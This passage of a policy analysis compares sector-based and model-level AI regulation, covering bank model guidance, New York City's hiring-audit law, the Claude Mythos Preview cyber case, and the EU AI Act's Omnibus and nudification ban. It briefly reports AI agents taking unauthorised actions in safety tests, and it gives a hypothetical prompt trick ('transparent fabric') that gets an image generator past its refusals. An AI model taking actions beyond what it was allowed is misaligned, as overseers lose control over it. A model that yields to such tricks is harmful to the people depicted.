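The Korean guidelines show how much a supervisor can add to an existing system. A financial company should use its existing incident-reporting channel to report at once if an AI incident threatens to spread through the financial system, or if it fears that one may occur. The EU's code for general-purpose models is less demanding about near misses, because the developer first judges whether the event undermines its safety case. But the Korean guidelines set no fixed deadline and state no penalty for failing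 to report.

Borrowed reporting channels can also miss harms they were not built to catch. Schwab and colleagues point out that an AI failure may trigger no report if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment. For example, a lending model could wrongly reject thousands of applicants while the bank's computers ran normally. But established operational resilience rules make financial firms group related incidents to find a common cause, which none of the AI texts in the mapping requires.

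### Whether supervised firms changed their behaviour

Schwab and colleagues classed 15 of the 21 provisions in the five financial documents as "enforceable soft law". They attribute this to the supervisor's existing relationship with the firms, which are already on its register and talk to it routinely. A firm that ignores the guidance can therefore expect a question about it at the next meeting. None of the 15 provisions comes from India, where the document was an advisory committee's report rather than an instruction from the supervisor.

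The researchers classed 15 of the 21 recommendations as enforceable because the bodies that issued them had enforcement powers, whether or not those bodies ever followed up on their guidance. This means financial supervisors could press firms to follow most of the recommendations, which is more than any summit host can do. The researchers did not measure whether firms complied.

Evidence that firms acted on such guidance is mostly indirect. One example is banks' reliance on SR 11-7. Another is from Chile, where the national consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that businesses resisted at first, but that chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. This is one person's account, and the chatbots may have come from suppliers that made the change for other reasons. Still, the Chilean case suggests that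 close supervision is not always necessary, because a consumer agency oversees shops less closely than a bank supervisor oversees banks.

Better evidence would include how many models validators rejected, how often examiners found unlisted models, and whether banks with stronger validation lost less money or treated customers more fairly. Outsiders can't easily collect it, because American law keeps most exchanges between a bank and its examiners confidential. A borrower has no public database, like the FDA's for medical device recalls, in which to check whether an examiner found fault with the model used to refuse a loan.

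### New York City's hiring law

For hiring software, by contrast, the public can see some of the results, and they are poor. New York City passed Local Law 144 in December 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law.

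Employers that use a covered tool to screen job candidates or staff seeking promotion have three main duties, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must publish a summary of the results. They must also tell candidates in New York that they use the tool, what it assesses, and how to ask for another selection process or an accommodation.

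The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the group it selects most often. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool selects 40 of the men and 28 of the women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7.

Impact ratio for women = 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70

Women are therefore selected 70% as often as men. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

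Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has met this part of the law, and the city's law alone lets it keep using the tool unchanged. An employer that publishes nothing may have broken the law even if it treats both sexes equally. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. The employer with the 0.70 ratio would reach 0.80 by selecting 32 women. Discrimination law still applies, so a rejected candidate might use the published figure in a lawsuit.

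The result also depends on the auditor's choices. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) finds that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also allow an auditor to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to each of ten companies, and the tool selects 40 men and 28 women at the first company but 40 of each at the other nine. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's would be 0.70 at the first company but 0.97 in the combined data, so the combined figure would hide the first company's problem.

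### Few audits and fewer complaints

In the first six months, employers published only 19 audits linked to the law, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched for evidence of compliance by 391 employers and found 18 with a published audit (4.6%) and 13 with a notice to candidates (3.3%). By early November 2024, researchers had found 116 audits in total.

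The 95% of employers with no published audit did not necessarily break the law. They may use no hiring software, or may have decided that their software falls outside the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight can argue that it needs no audit. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers used covered tools. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers did, but only 9% if 200 did.

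Candidates can do little to fill this gap. Those who never learn that software rejected their application have no reason to complain about it. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, on a study with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find the audits and notices or use them.

New York City relied mainly on complaints to find violations of Local Law 144, its law on hiring software. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors called the city's complaint line about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department had received only two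 complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), a company blog post.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. Because the review covered only companies that had published something, it could not find employers that used a covered tool and published nothing. DiNapoli similarly wrote in his own summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

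Timko and Schmidt give the fullest account of the city's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm carries out bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. DCWP saw no evidence of widespread violations and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, promising better handling of complaints, closer reviews of audits, and more use of the city's technical experts. But it declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, the changes most likely to uncover employers that publish nothing.

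A new commissioner, Sam Levine, has since made DCWP more aggressive, with more money and staff, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). But DCWP also enforces many other consumer and labour laws, so hiring software may not get much of the extra attention. The city has also ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, under *Local Law 25 of 2026*. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a wider move towards regulating AI's effects on workers and consumers.

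### Supervision and the rival explanations

| | Financial guidance | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None by itself | Binding, with civil penalties |
| Who checks | A supervisor in regular contact | A city agency that relied mainly on complaints |
| Who decides what is covered | The firm, but the supervisor can challenge it | The employer, with little challenge so far |
| What the public can see | Very little | Some audits and notices |
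| Evidence of effect | Reports of wide reliance on SR 11-7, but no measured results | Few audits, and unknown compliance |

This comparison gives some support to the case for standing supervisors. It also shows that making a rule binding can achieve little. Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the voluntary Seoul commitments published a safety framework, while 18 of 391 New York employers published an audit under a binding law. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the Seoul signatories all built AI and had chosen to take part. But a government that passes a law and waits for complaints may get less disclosure than a summit that sets a deadline for named companies.

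Finance and hiring also differ in ways other than supervision. Large banks have lawyers, statisticians and compliance staff, while many employers have none of these. Banks also lose money when a faulty credit model leads to bad loans. An employer with a biased hiring tool may miss some good recruits, but most of the harm falls on the people the tool rejects. A bank might therefore validate its credit model even if no examiner asked, and the spread of SR 11-7 to firms outside bank supervision is consistent with that.

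Low penalties are a weaker explanation. The maximum is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year. A $20,000 audit would be worth buying if an employer faced even about a 4% chance of paying that maximum. But an employer that published nothing had little reason to expect even a 4% chance. Higher fines would not help much while the city had no good way to find violations.

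Employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers them probably matters most. An employer with a poor impact ratio has a reason to conclude that its tool is not covered, because publishing the ratio could invite a lawsuit. But this freedom results partly from weak supervision. A bank examiner can ask for a bank's model inventory and question why a model is missing from it. New York could similarly require employers to give DCWP a list of their hiring tools and how they use them, including tools they believe are exempt. The department could then check a sample without waiting for complaints.

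Researchers could soon separate some of these explanations. If New York employers publish many more audits under Levine while the law stays the same, stronger enforcement will be the most likely reason. Large banks that hire in New York offer another test, because examiners supervise their credit models but not their compliance with the city's hiring law. If these banks validate their credit models carefully but neglect their hiring audits, the size of their compliance departments cannot explain the difference, although their financial interest in good lending still could. The American regulators' decision in April 2026 may help separate that interest from the effect of supervision, because it gave banks less reason to fear an examiner's criticism, while they still lose money when their credit models fail. Any cuts to their validation teams would suggest how much of the work they had been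 doing to satisfy examiners.

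## Whether sector rules can reach general-purpose models

If a bank runs its customer service on a general-purpose model, a bank examiner can ask how staff tested the model and what they do when it fails, but usually has no authority over the company that trained it. The same model may also draft letters in a hospital and summarise maintenance logs at a power station.

The hardest objection to the sector approach is that developers largely determine a general-purpose model's abilities during training, before any hospital or bank buys it. For instance, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on the developer's training data and safety work. Schwab and colleagues point out that if a model can produce such images, people may make them wherever it is available.

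### What sector rules cover in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues counted how often sector rules reach developers. In June and July 2026 they read, in full, laws, guidance, strategies and bills from 20 middle-power jurisdictions, including Kenya, Peru, Japan and the EU. They kept the 101 documents that deal specifically with general-purpose AI or its particular dangers, and recorded every provision on four subjects: assessing severe risks, testing models or checking claims about them, banning uses or abilities and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. A language model proposed most of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

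A quarter of the documents govern a single sector. Finance has the most sector provisions (21), followed by digital services (17) and criminal law (12), while health has eight. Very few of these provisions deal with the model itself.

| Provisions | Number |
|---|---|
| In all 101 documents | 382 |
| In the 25 sector documents | 97 |
| Of those 97, addressed to providers (companies that supply a model or a product built on one) | 25 |
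| Of those 25, about evaluating the model itself | 4 |
| Of those four, enforceable | 0 |

Three of the four come from Singapore's health authorities and the fourth from the British competition regulator. Every sector provision that a regulator can enforce applies to a system already running inside an organisation that the regulator supervises.

The mapping leaves out the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, so it cannot show whether a sector regulator in a developer's home country could do more. It also leaves out military rules and sector laws that are not specific to this kind of AI. For example, it would not count a medical device law that applies to all software, although such a law may well protect patients.

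Documents that cover AI in every field rarely reach general-purpose models better than sector rules do. Only 85 of the 382 provisions are binding, ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, and outside the EU and South Korea almost nothing binds a developer before it releases a model. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 let organisations check themselves, and most name a kind of test without saying what result would count as a pass. By contrast, an American medical device maker with a change control plan has to state its pass marks in advance. A government that wants to control models therefore has to put a duty on the developer, say what the developer must show, and give somebody the power to act on the result, which a general AI law does not necessarily do.

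### Failures that nobody has to report

A regulator that cannot examine a model before release depends on reports of failures afterwards. For a reporting duty to work, a company must know who receives the report, which events count, when the report is due and what happens if it fails to report. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, but only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in the EU's AI Act, and the third requires Brazil's courts to report failures of generative AI within 72 hours. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, though EU law applies in two of them, France and Germany.

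Eight of the 27 provisions use a reporting channel that a government built for something else, such as financial crime, cyberattacks or data breaches. As with the financial guidance, these channels keep their original *trigger*, the event that makes a report necessary.

Suppose a developer updates a model and the new version occasionally drops the word "not". A hospital tells a patient by letter to take a medicine they should avoid, a bank tells a customer that an uninsured account is insured, and a power company logs a faulty valve as safe. No personal data has leaked, no service has gone down and no payment looks suspicious, so a borrowed reporting channel may not require any of the three to report the error. Staff at each organisation may assume it is a single mistake and correct it. Anyone who saw all three errors would suspect the model, but none of the 101 documents creates a body to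 collect such reports across fields and developers.

Sector regulators could fix the reporting triggers fairly easily. Israel's money-laundering authority tells firms to file a report when their suspicion arises from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. Indian guidelines add AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations should report to the national computer emergency team within six hours.

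Combining reports from different sectors is harder, because no sector regulator has that job. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has the same weakness. Schwab and colleagues cite research by Gomez and colleagues, who found that the law has no way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report, and no duty to report near misses. An office that received incident reports from every regulator would help under either approach.

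### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that, according to the company's own tests, could find hidden software flaws faster and on a larger scale than any existing tool or human team. Anthropic did not release it to the public. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, from the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes how the company worked with the US government to give a small group of vetted companies access for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing. Banks, hospitals and power companies often run the same operating systems and network equipment, so a model that can find flaws in this shared technology is a danger to all three.

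Financial officials reacted quickly. On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the chief executives of five of the largest banks. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. White House adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

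American regulators in each field had real powers over the organisations that Mythos might endanger, but not over the release of the model.

| Regulators | What they could do | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Question banks about their defences and order them to fix weaknesses | Make Anthropic hand over its test results or delay a release |
| Health | Make the manufacturers of connected medical devices deal with security flaws | Review Mythos as a medical device, since Anthropic did not offer it for medical use |
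| Energy | Enforce security standards on companies that run the power grid | Stop a developer from giving the model to people who might attack the grid |

Ten days after the Treasury meeting, the banking regulators issued their new guidance on models and left out generative AI. Including it would not have helped much with Mythos, because the guidance deals with models that banks use, and the worry was that somebody else would use Mythos against them.

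The officials could warn the banks in time because Anthropic had held the model back and said what it could do. If a developer had released a similar model without warning, banks would have had to repair their systems while criminals were already using the model. Other companies were not far behind, and the law firm A&O Shearman notes that OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, its own system for cybersecurity work. Semafor's *Fed, Treasury summon Wall Street chiefs over AI fears* (2026) concluded that Mythos had shown how far regulators lag behind the latest models.

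Laws aimed at models would probably not have prevented a public release that April either. SB 53 was in force, but it does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. The EU's AI Office could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August. None of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found in the 20 jurisdictions they studied bans a model for its hacking ability.

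The case supports the critics of sector rules on the main point, since no sector regulator had authority over Anthropic's decision. But even a strict rule for developers would not have repaired any bank's software. Someone still had to get the banks to make the repairs, and bank supervisors were the obvious choice.

### Rules aimed at the models

Three laws now put duties directly on the developers of the most capable models, and a US executive order invites developers to co-operate voluntarily.

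| Measure | Models covered | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to be those above 10²⁵ training operations, though officials can designate others | Test the model, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶, with the heaviest duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
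| South Korea's AI Framework Act | At least 10²⁶, state of the art, and able to cause severe harm | Assess and reduce risks, monitor accidents, send the results to the ministry | 30 million won (about $21,000) |
| US order of June 2026 | Chosen by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | None | None |

The EU's duties are the most demanding. A developer must carry out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously. The code of practice gives more detail, including tests of how much a model adds to what a user could already do. Such a test might measure how much further novices get in planning a biological weapon with the model than with only a search engine. Schwab and colleagues found this kind of test in just one other document, from the UK's AI Security Institute.

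Developers that have not signed the code do not yet have an official technical standard they can follow to meet the Act's duties. The EU has also removed the European Commission's power to extend a code to every developer.

California relies more on public disclosure and on the limits that developers set for themselves. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can learn about a serious failure quickly, but it has no general power to approve a model or keep it off the market.

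South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that Korean officials called its safety duties for frontier AI a world first. SB 53, however, had come into force three weeks earlier. The Korean act lets the science ministry inspect a company's premises, demand data and order the company to correct a violation. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* lists ignoring such an order as a ground for a fine, but not neglecting the safety duties themselves. A developer that neglects those duties therefore seems to risk a fine only if it also ignores an order to comply.

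The fines also differ enormously. For a developer with worldwide sales of $50 billion, the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California and about $21,000 in South Korea. The Korean government has also put off most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. A critique from the privacy association IAPP argues that the ministry set its threshold high to cover as few companies as possible.

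Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves about Korean law. They state in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but in their detailed findings they count Article 30 of the Korean act as such a duty. The headings in a translation from the Korea Legislation Research Institute suggest an explanation. Article 30 is about "support for verification and certification", which sounds like help for companies that want their AI checked. The duties to assess risks and report the results to the ministry are in Article 32, which is headed "obligation to ensure AI safety".

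South Korea therefore requires developers of the largest models to assess risks, but apparently not to run any particular test. The researchers' summary is right in that narrow sense, but a developer could hardly assess a model's risks well without testing it. The act also has no channel for reporting serious incidents, although the ministry was consulting on further rules in the summer of 2026.

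The US federal government took a voluntary approach. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, after withdrawing an earlier version over worries about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a scheme in which developers can let the government examine a model before release. It expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A month before the order, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had voluntarily agreed to let a federal testing centre evaluate their models, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

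Under the June order, the NSA runs classified tests of what a model can do, according to Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm. These tests measure the danger more directly than counting training operations does, though outsiders cannot check them. If the director decides that a model qualifies, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. Lawyers and reporters disagree about what happens next. Pillsbury describes a release to other "trusted partners", such as companies that would use the model to find flaws in their own systems, while the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) describes a broader release.

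The difference matters for defending a power grid. American grid security standards give a company up to 35 days to assess a new security patch, then another 35 to install it or plan some other protection. If the public can use the model after 30 days, a company following this timetable may still be exposed. Giving trusted partners access some weeks before the public would be safer.

The order's binding instructions apply to the government itself. The federal cybersecurity agency must issue directives on defending civilian government systems, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The government also has stronger powers over models. In the same month, it used export controls to make Anthropic bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But export controls limit who may use a model without requiring its developer to test it.

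These measures answer the objection that a sector regulator cannot reach the developer, but borders still limit them because each comes from one jurisdiction. Criminals could attack a French hospital with a model that its developer never offered in the EU, and the AI Office could do little about it. South Korea's act covers conduct abroad that affects people in South Korea, but a developer with no staff or customers there has little reason to fear a $21,000 fine.

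### The case for concentrating on use

Supporters of sector rules reply that most recorded harm arises when people use AI. The patient whose tumour an AI scan reader misses, the pedestrian dragged by a driverless taxi and the applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool were all harmed in a particular field, and that field's regulator is the natural choice to prevent a repeat. Such harms seem to be becoming more common. Schwab and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before.

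Records of past harm are of little use for assessing disasters that have not happened yet. No database would list a pandemic caused with a model's help until people were already ill. Some dangerous incidents also happen before a model reaches any regulated field. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action 19 times in ten test runs. Two frontier developers published similar accounts from their own testing, and some of the agents' actions affected real systems and people. A hospital or bank regulator would have had no part in those tests.

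Another argument for sector rules is that they outlast thresholds based on computing power. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. Four years after training a model with 10²⁶ operations, developers could train an equally capable one with about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below all three legal thresholds. A law against discrimination in hiring would still apply to an employer's software, no matter how the developer trained it.

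A more efficient successor to a model could fall below a computing-power threshold, which is a good reason not to rely on computing power alone. EU officials can designate a model that the threshold would miss. South Korea also considers what a model can do, but only if the model reaches the threshold, so its law would not cover the more efficient successor. Rules on use can also become outdated. Officials had to amend the UN regulation on lane keeping within 18 months to allow higher speeds, and American bank regulators withdrew their main guidance on models just as banks were adopting generative AI.

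Rules on use are easier to enforce, however. In the mapping, about half of the 90 bans on particular uses are binding, compared with a fifth of the 24 bans on particular abilities. Legislators can often extend an old ban, such as one on fraud, to cover people who commit the offence with AI. But a regulator can usually enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has broken it, whereas a developer can test for a dangerous ability before release. Waiting for a violation is tolerable if the harm is an unfair loan decision that a bank can reverse, but it is a poor way to deal with a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

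Sector regulators can also influence developers through their customers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. A developer that wants to sell to banks there has a reason to co-operate, even though the central bank does not supervise it. The EU's law on digital resilience in finance goes further by letting financial supervisors inspect technology companies that many banks depend on. Officials could use similar powers over a developer if enough banks came to rely on its model.

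This could work well for the model that drops the word "not", because the developer wants to keep its hospitals and banks as customers. It does much less about somebody who uses a model to attack a bank, because the attacker has no contract with the bank and may be using a model the bank has never bought. Banking supervisors can make the bank harder to attack, but they need the developer, or a regulator with access to its tests, to warn them what the model can do.

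## Whether regional rules spread, or are diluted and avoided

A regional law can substitute for a global agreement only if firms or governments elsewhere adopt its standards. The EU's AI Act is the best test of whether this happens, because no other AI law imposes binding duties across so large a market.

### The AI Act's tiers

The Act divides uses of AI into four tiers, with separate duties for general-purpose models.

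| Tier | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, inferring workers' emotions | Nobody may sell or use the system, with narrow exceptions |
| High-risk | Hiring, credit scoring, border control, AI safety parts in lifts and medical devices | Manage risks, check training data, keep records, allow human oversight and assess the system before sale |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output |
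| Minimal | Spam filters | None specific to this tier |

A company abroad must also comply if people in the EU use its system's output. An American firm that uses AI to rank job applicants for an employer in Paris would have to meet the rules for high-risk systems. But Park notes that a system on the high-risk list is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights. The provider makes that judgement itself.

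### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU has applied the Act in stages, with bans from February 2025 and most high-risk duties due on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* sets out the new dates.

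| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The delay occurred mainly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that firms would use to show compliance. Without them, a maker of hiring software would have had to prove that its training data were good enough with no agreed test of data quality.

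Others wanted a delay to help European companies compete. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* backs a call by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, to pause the main high-risk rules. The article points out that American companies produced 40 large foundation models in a year, Chinese companies 15 and European companies three. The high-risk duties had not yet started to apply, so they can explain little of this gap.

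Critics object to the delay for opposite reasons. Perugini, in *Europe's regulatory double bind*, calls it a retreat and argues that Europe now loses control over its own rules whether it enforces them or backs down. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) objects that the Omnibus kept excessive demands on high-risk systems and only delayed them. Both criticisms can be fair, because the EU postponed protection for job applicants and borrowers without settling whether the duties were well designed.

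The Commission had wanted to tie the new start date to the standards being ready, but legislators chose fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) reported in April that the European Parliament had backed fixed dates by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Fixed dates prevent the standards bodies from delaying the law indefinitely, but the standards could still be late. The bodies were aiming for late 2026. If they meet that target, firms will have about a year to prepare. If they miss it by a year, the EU will face the same problem again in December 2027.

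For some products the delay could last much longer. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same model after it without the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 that has never met those duties. The exemption also discourages providers from changing an old design, even to make it fairer.

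Besides moving dates, the Omnibus took AI in machinery out of most of the Act's high-risk regime and left it to the EU's machinery law, a shift from a law covering all sectors towards a sector rule. It also softened a duty already in force, so that companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. Governments must instead help companies teach their staff about AI.

Legislators rejected one of the Commission's proposed cuts, which would have ended the duty to register a system when its provider decides that it falls outside the high-risk tier. Sixty civil-society groups warned that this cut could turn the Act into "a form of self-regulation", according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Ratchet* (2026). The final text keeps the duty, with a simpler form. Registration matters because officials can't question an exemption they don't know about. A list of exempt hiring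 tools in New York would be useful for the same reason.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, though national authorities keep the lead in fields such as finance and policing. The Omnibus weakened and delayed the duties of many ordinary firms but kept those of the largest model developers on schedule.

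### When firms follow one standard everywhere

Before the EU AI Act was final, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively forecast a Brussels effect for parts of it, especially among large American companies with high-risk systems. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* expected only a limited effect overall. It said the rules could spread if companies apply them to customers elsewhere or if other governments copy them into their own law.

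Whether a company that has already complied in Europe uses one standard everywhere or maintains two versions depends on the kind of duty, as these invented figures illustrate.

| What the EU requires | Yearly cost of a separate version for other markets | Yearly cost of using the EU version there | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt data storage | €5 million | €2 million | One standard |
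| A detailed risk report | €0.1 million | €1 million | EU only |
| A safeguard trained into the model | €20 million | €8 million | One standard |
| A filter that checks users' requests | €0.2 million | €8 million | EU only |

Christoph doubts that the AI Act will spread as the GDPR did, but this doubt applies to paperwork, while Iradukunda's reply concerns safeguards trained into the model. A company that publishes a risk report everywhere may expose itself to lawsuits or help its rivals. Christoph accepts that EU rules could shape frontier models if they eventually require changes to the model itself. According to Schwab and colleagues, this would happen only if officials specify those requirements early enough.

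Filters complicate Iradukunda's argument because a company can switch them on by country. In January 2026 the social network X said it would block its chatbot Grok from producing images of real people in underwear wherever that is illegal. The block did not cover users elsewhere. A rule that requires a result, such as no sexual images of real people without consent, therefore spreads only if the company achieves that result in the model itself.

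A company can also keep its product out of Europe. In 2024 Apple held back some AI features from iPhones in the EU, citing the bloc's competition rules for large platforms, and released them there the following spring. Meta withheld some of its models that handle images, citing unpredictable European regulation. Neither decision was mainly about the AI Act's high-risk duties, which did not yet apply. But both cases show that large developers will go without European customers for a time, which weakens the assumption that they can't give up the European market.

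### Evidence of copying so far

The GDPR has changed what companies tell customers around the world, but in 2025 there was still little sign of the AI Act doing so. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that language model providers still follow the GDPR's terminology in their privacy policies, even where the law does not oblige them to. The policies showed only faint traces of the AI Act, and just one provider, France's Mistral, mentioned it explicitly. However, the study appeared nine months before the AI Office could enforce its rules, and companies would not usually describe their work on model safety in a privacy policy.

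A company can add a paragraph on the EU AI Act to its policies without changing its product, so a mention of the Act would prove little. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that the real test is whether people can tell when someone is using AI on them and challenge a harmful result.

Governments have copied the Act less than its supporters hoped. Park lists Canada, Brazil and South Korea as countries that modelled AI bills on it. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, adds Peru, which has passed two AI laws that echo the European approach. Analysts warn that Peru lacks the capacity to enforce them. Canada's bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, and Brazil's had not become law by the end of July 2026.

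That leaves South Korea as the clearest case of a functioning law in the European style. Its law also shows how a rule can weaken when another country adopts it. The two laws share many duties, but because Korea's threshold is higher and its fines are tiny, only the European law would give a Korean developer much reason to worry about breaking them.

In a smaller example, California's legislature moved the start of a law on labelling AI-generated content from 1 January to 2 August 2026, matching the EU's date, according to JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026*. European influence here gave companies seven more months before the Californian duty applied. The EU then gave systems already on sale another four months, so the two timetables diverged again.

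*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the Brussels effect with another account of how rules spread, in which the AI Act is one approach among several and governments engage in open-ended learning from each other. The second account fits the record better. Korean legislators borrowed the idea of duties for very large models but changed almost all the details, while Californian legislators borrowed a date. This kind of borrowing is useful but cannot guarantee a minimum standard everywhere, which is what people want from a global agreement on biological weapons or runaway AI agents.

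### The ban on "nudification" apps

The Omnibus also contains the EU's fastest AI rule. Around the turn of 2026, users of X got Grok to digitally undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. Such tools were already common. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, cites research in which up to 95% of online deepfakes were non-consensual pornography, and 99% of deepfake pornography targeted women. Members of the European Parliament added a ban on nudification apps to their version of the Omnibus that spring, legislators adopted the final text in June, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

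The ban became enforceable about 11 months after the scandal, whereas the Act itself took about three years. Legislators were lucky that they could attach the ban to the Omnibus, which they had to pass before 2 August to stop the high-risk duties from applying. They also had little to negotiate, because few people will defend an app that digitally undresses schoolgirls. A ban on emotion-reading software in shops, for example, would have met far more opposition.

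The ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Cooley explains that a provider breaks it in either of two situations:

- the provider intends the system to make such material; or
- people can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse.

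An organisation that uses someone else's system breaks the ban only if it uses the system for that purpose.

Suppose a company sells a general image generator that refuses to undress people, but thousands of users discover that it will if they ask for "transparent fabric". The company could be liable under the AI Act if it knew of the trick and did nothing. A furniture shop that uses the same generator for its catalogue would not be liable. If users had to retrain the model to remove its safeguards, the developer would have a good defence, because retraining is a significant technical change. The Act generally doesn't cover a private person who makes the images at home, so the victim would have to rely on criminal law.

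This rule is unusual because it targets a specific harm but covers a broad range of technology. It applies to a general-purpose image model regardless of which sector uses it, and it makes the developer responsible for what the model can do as well as for what the developer meant it to do. Michael McNamara, who helped lead Parliament's work on the Omnibus, described this as "stopping it at source". Legislators could use the same two-part test for other dangerous abilities, though it would be harder to apply where experts disagree about what counts as dangerous.

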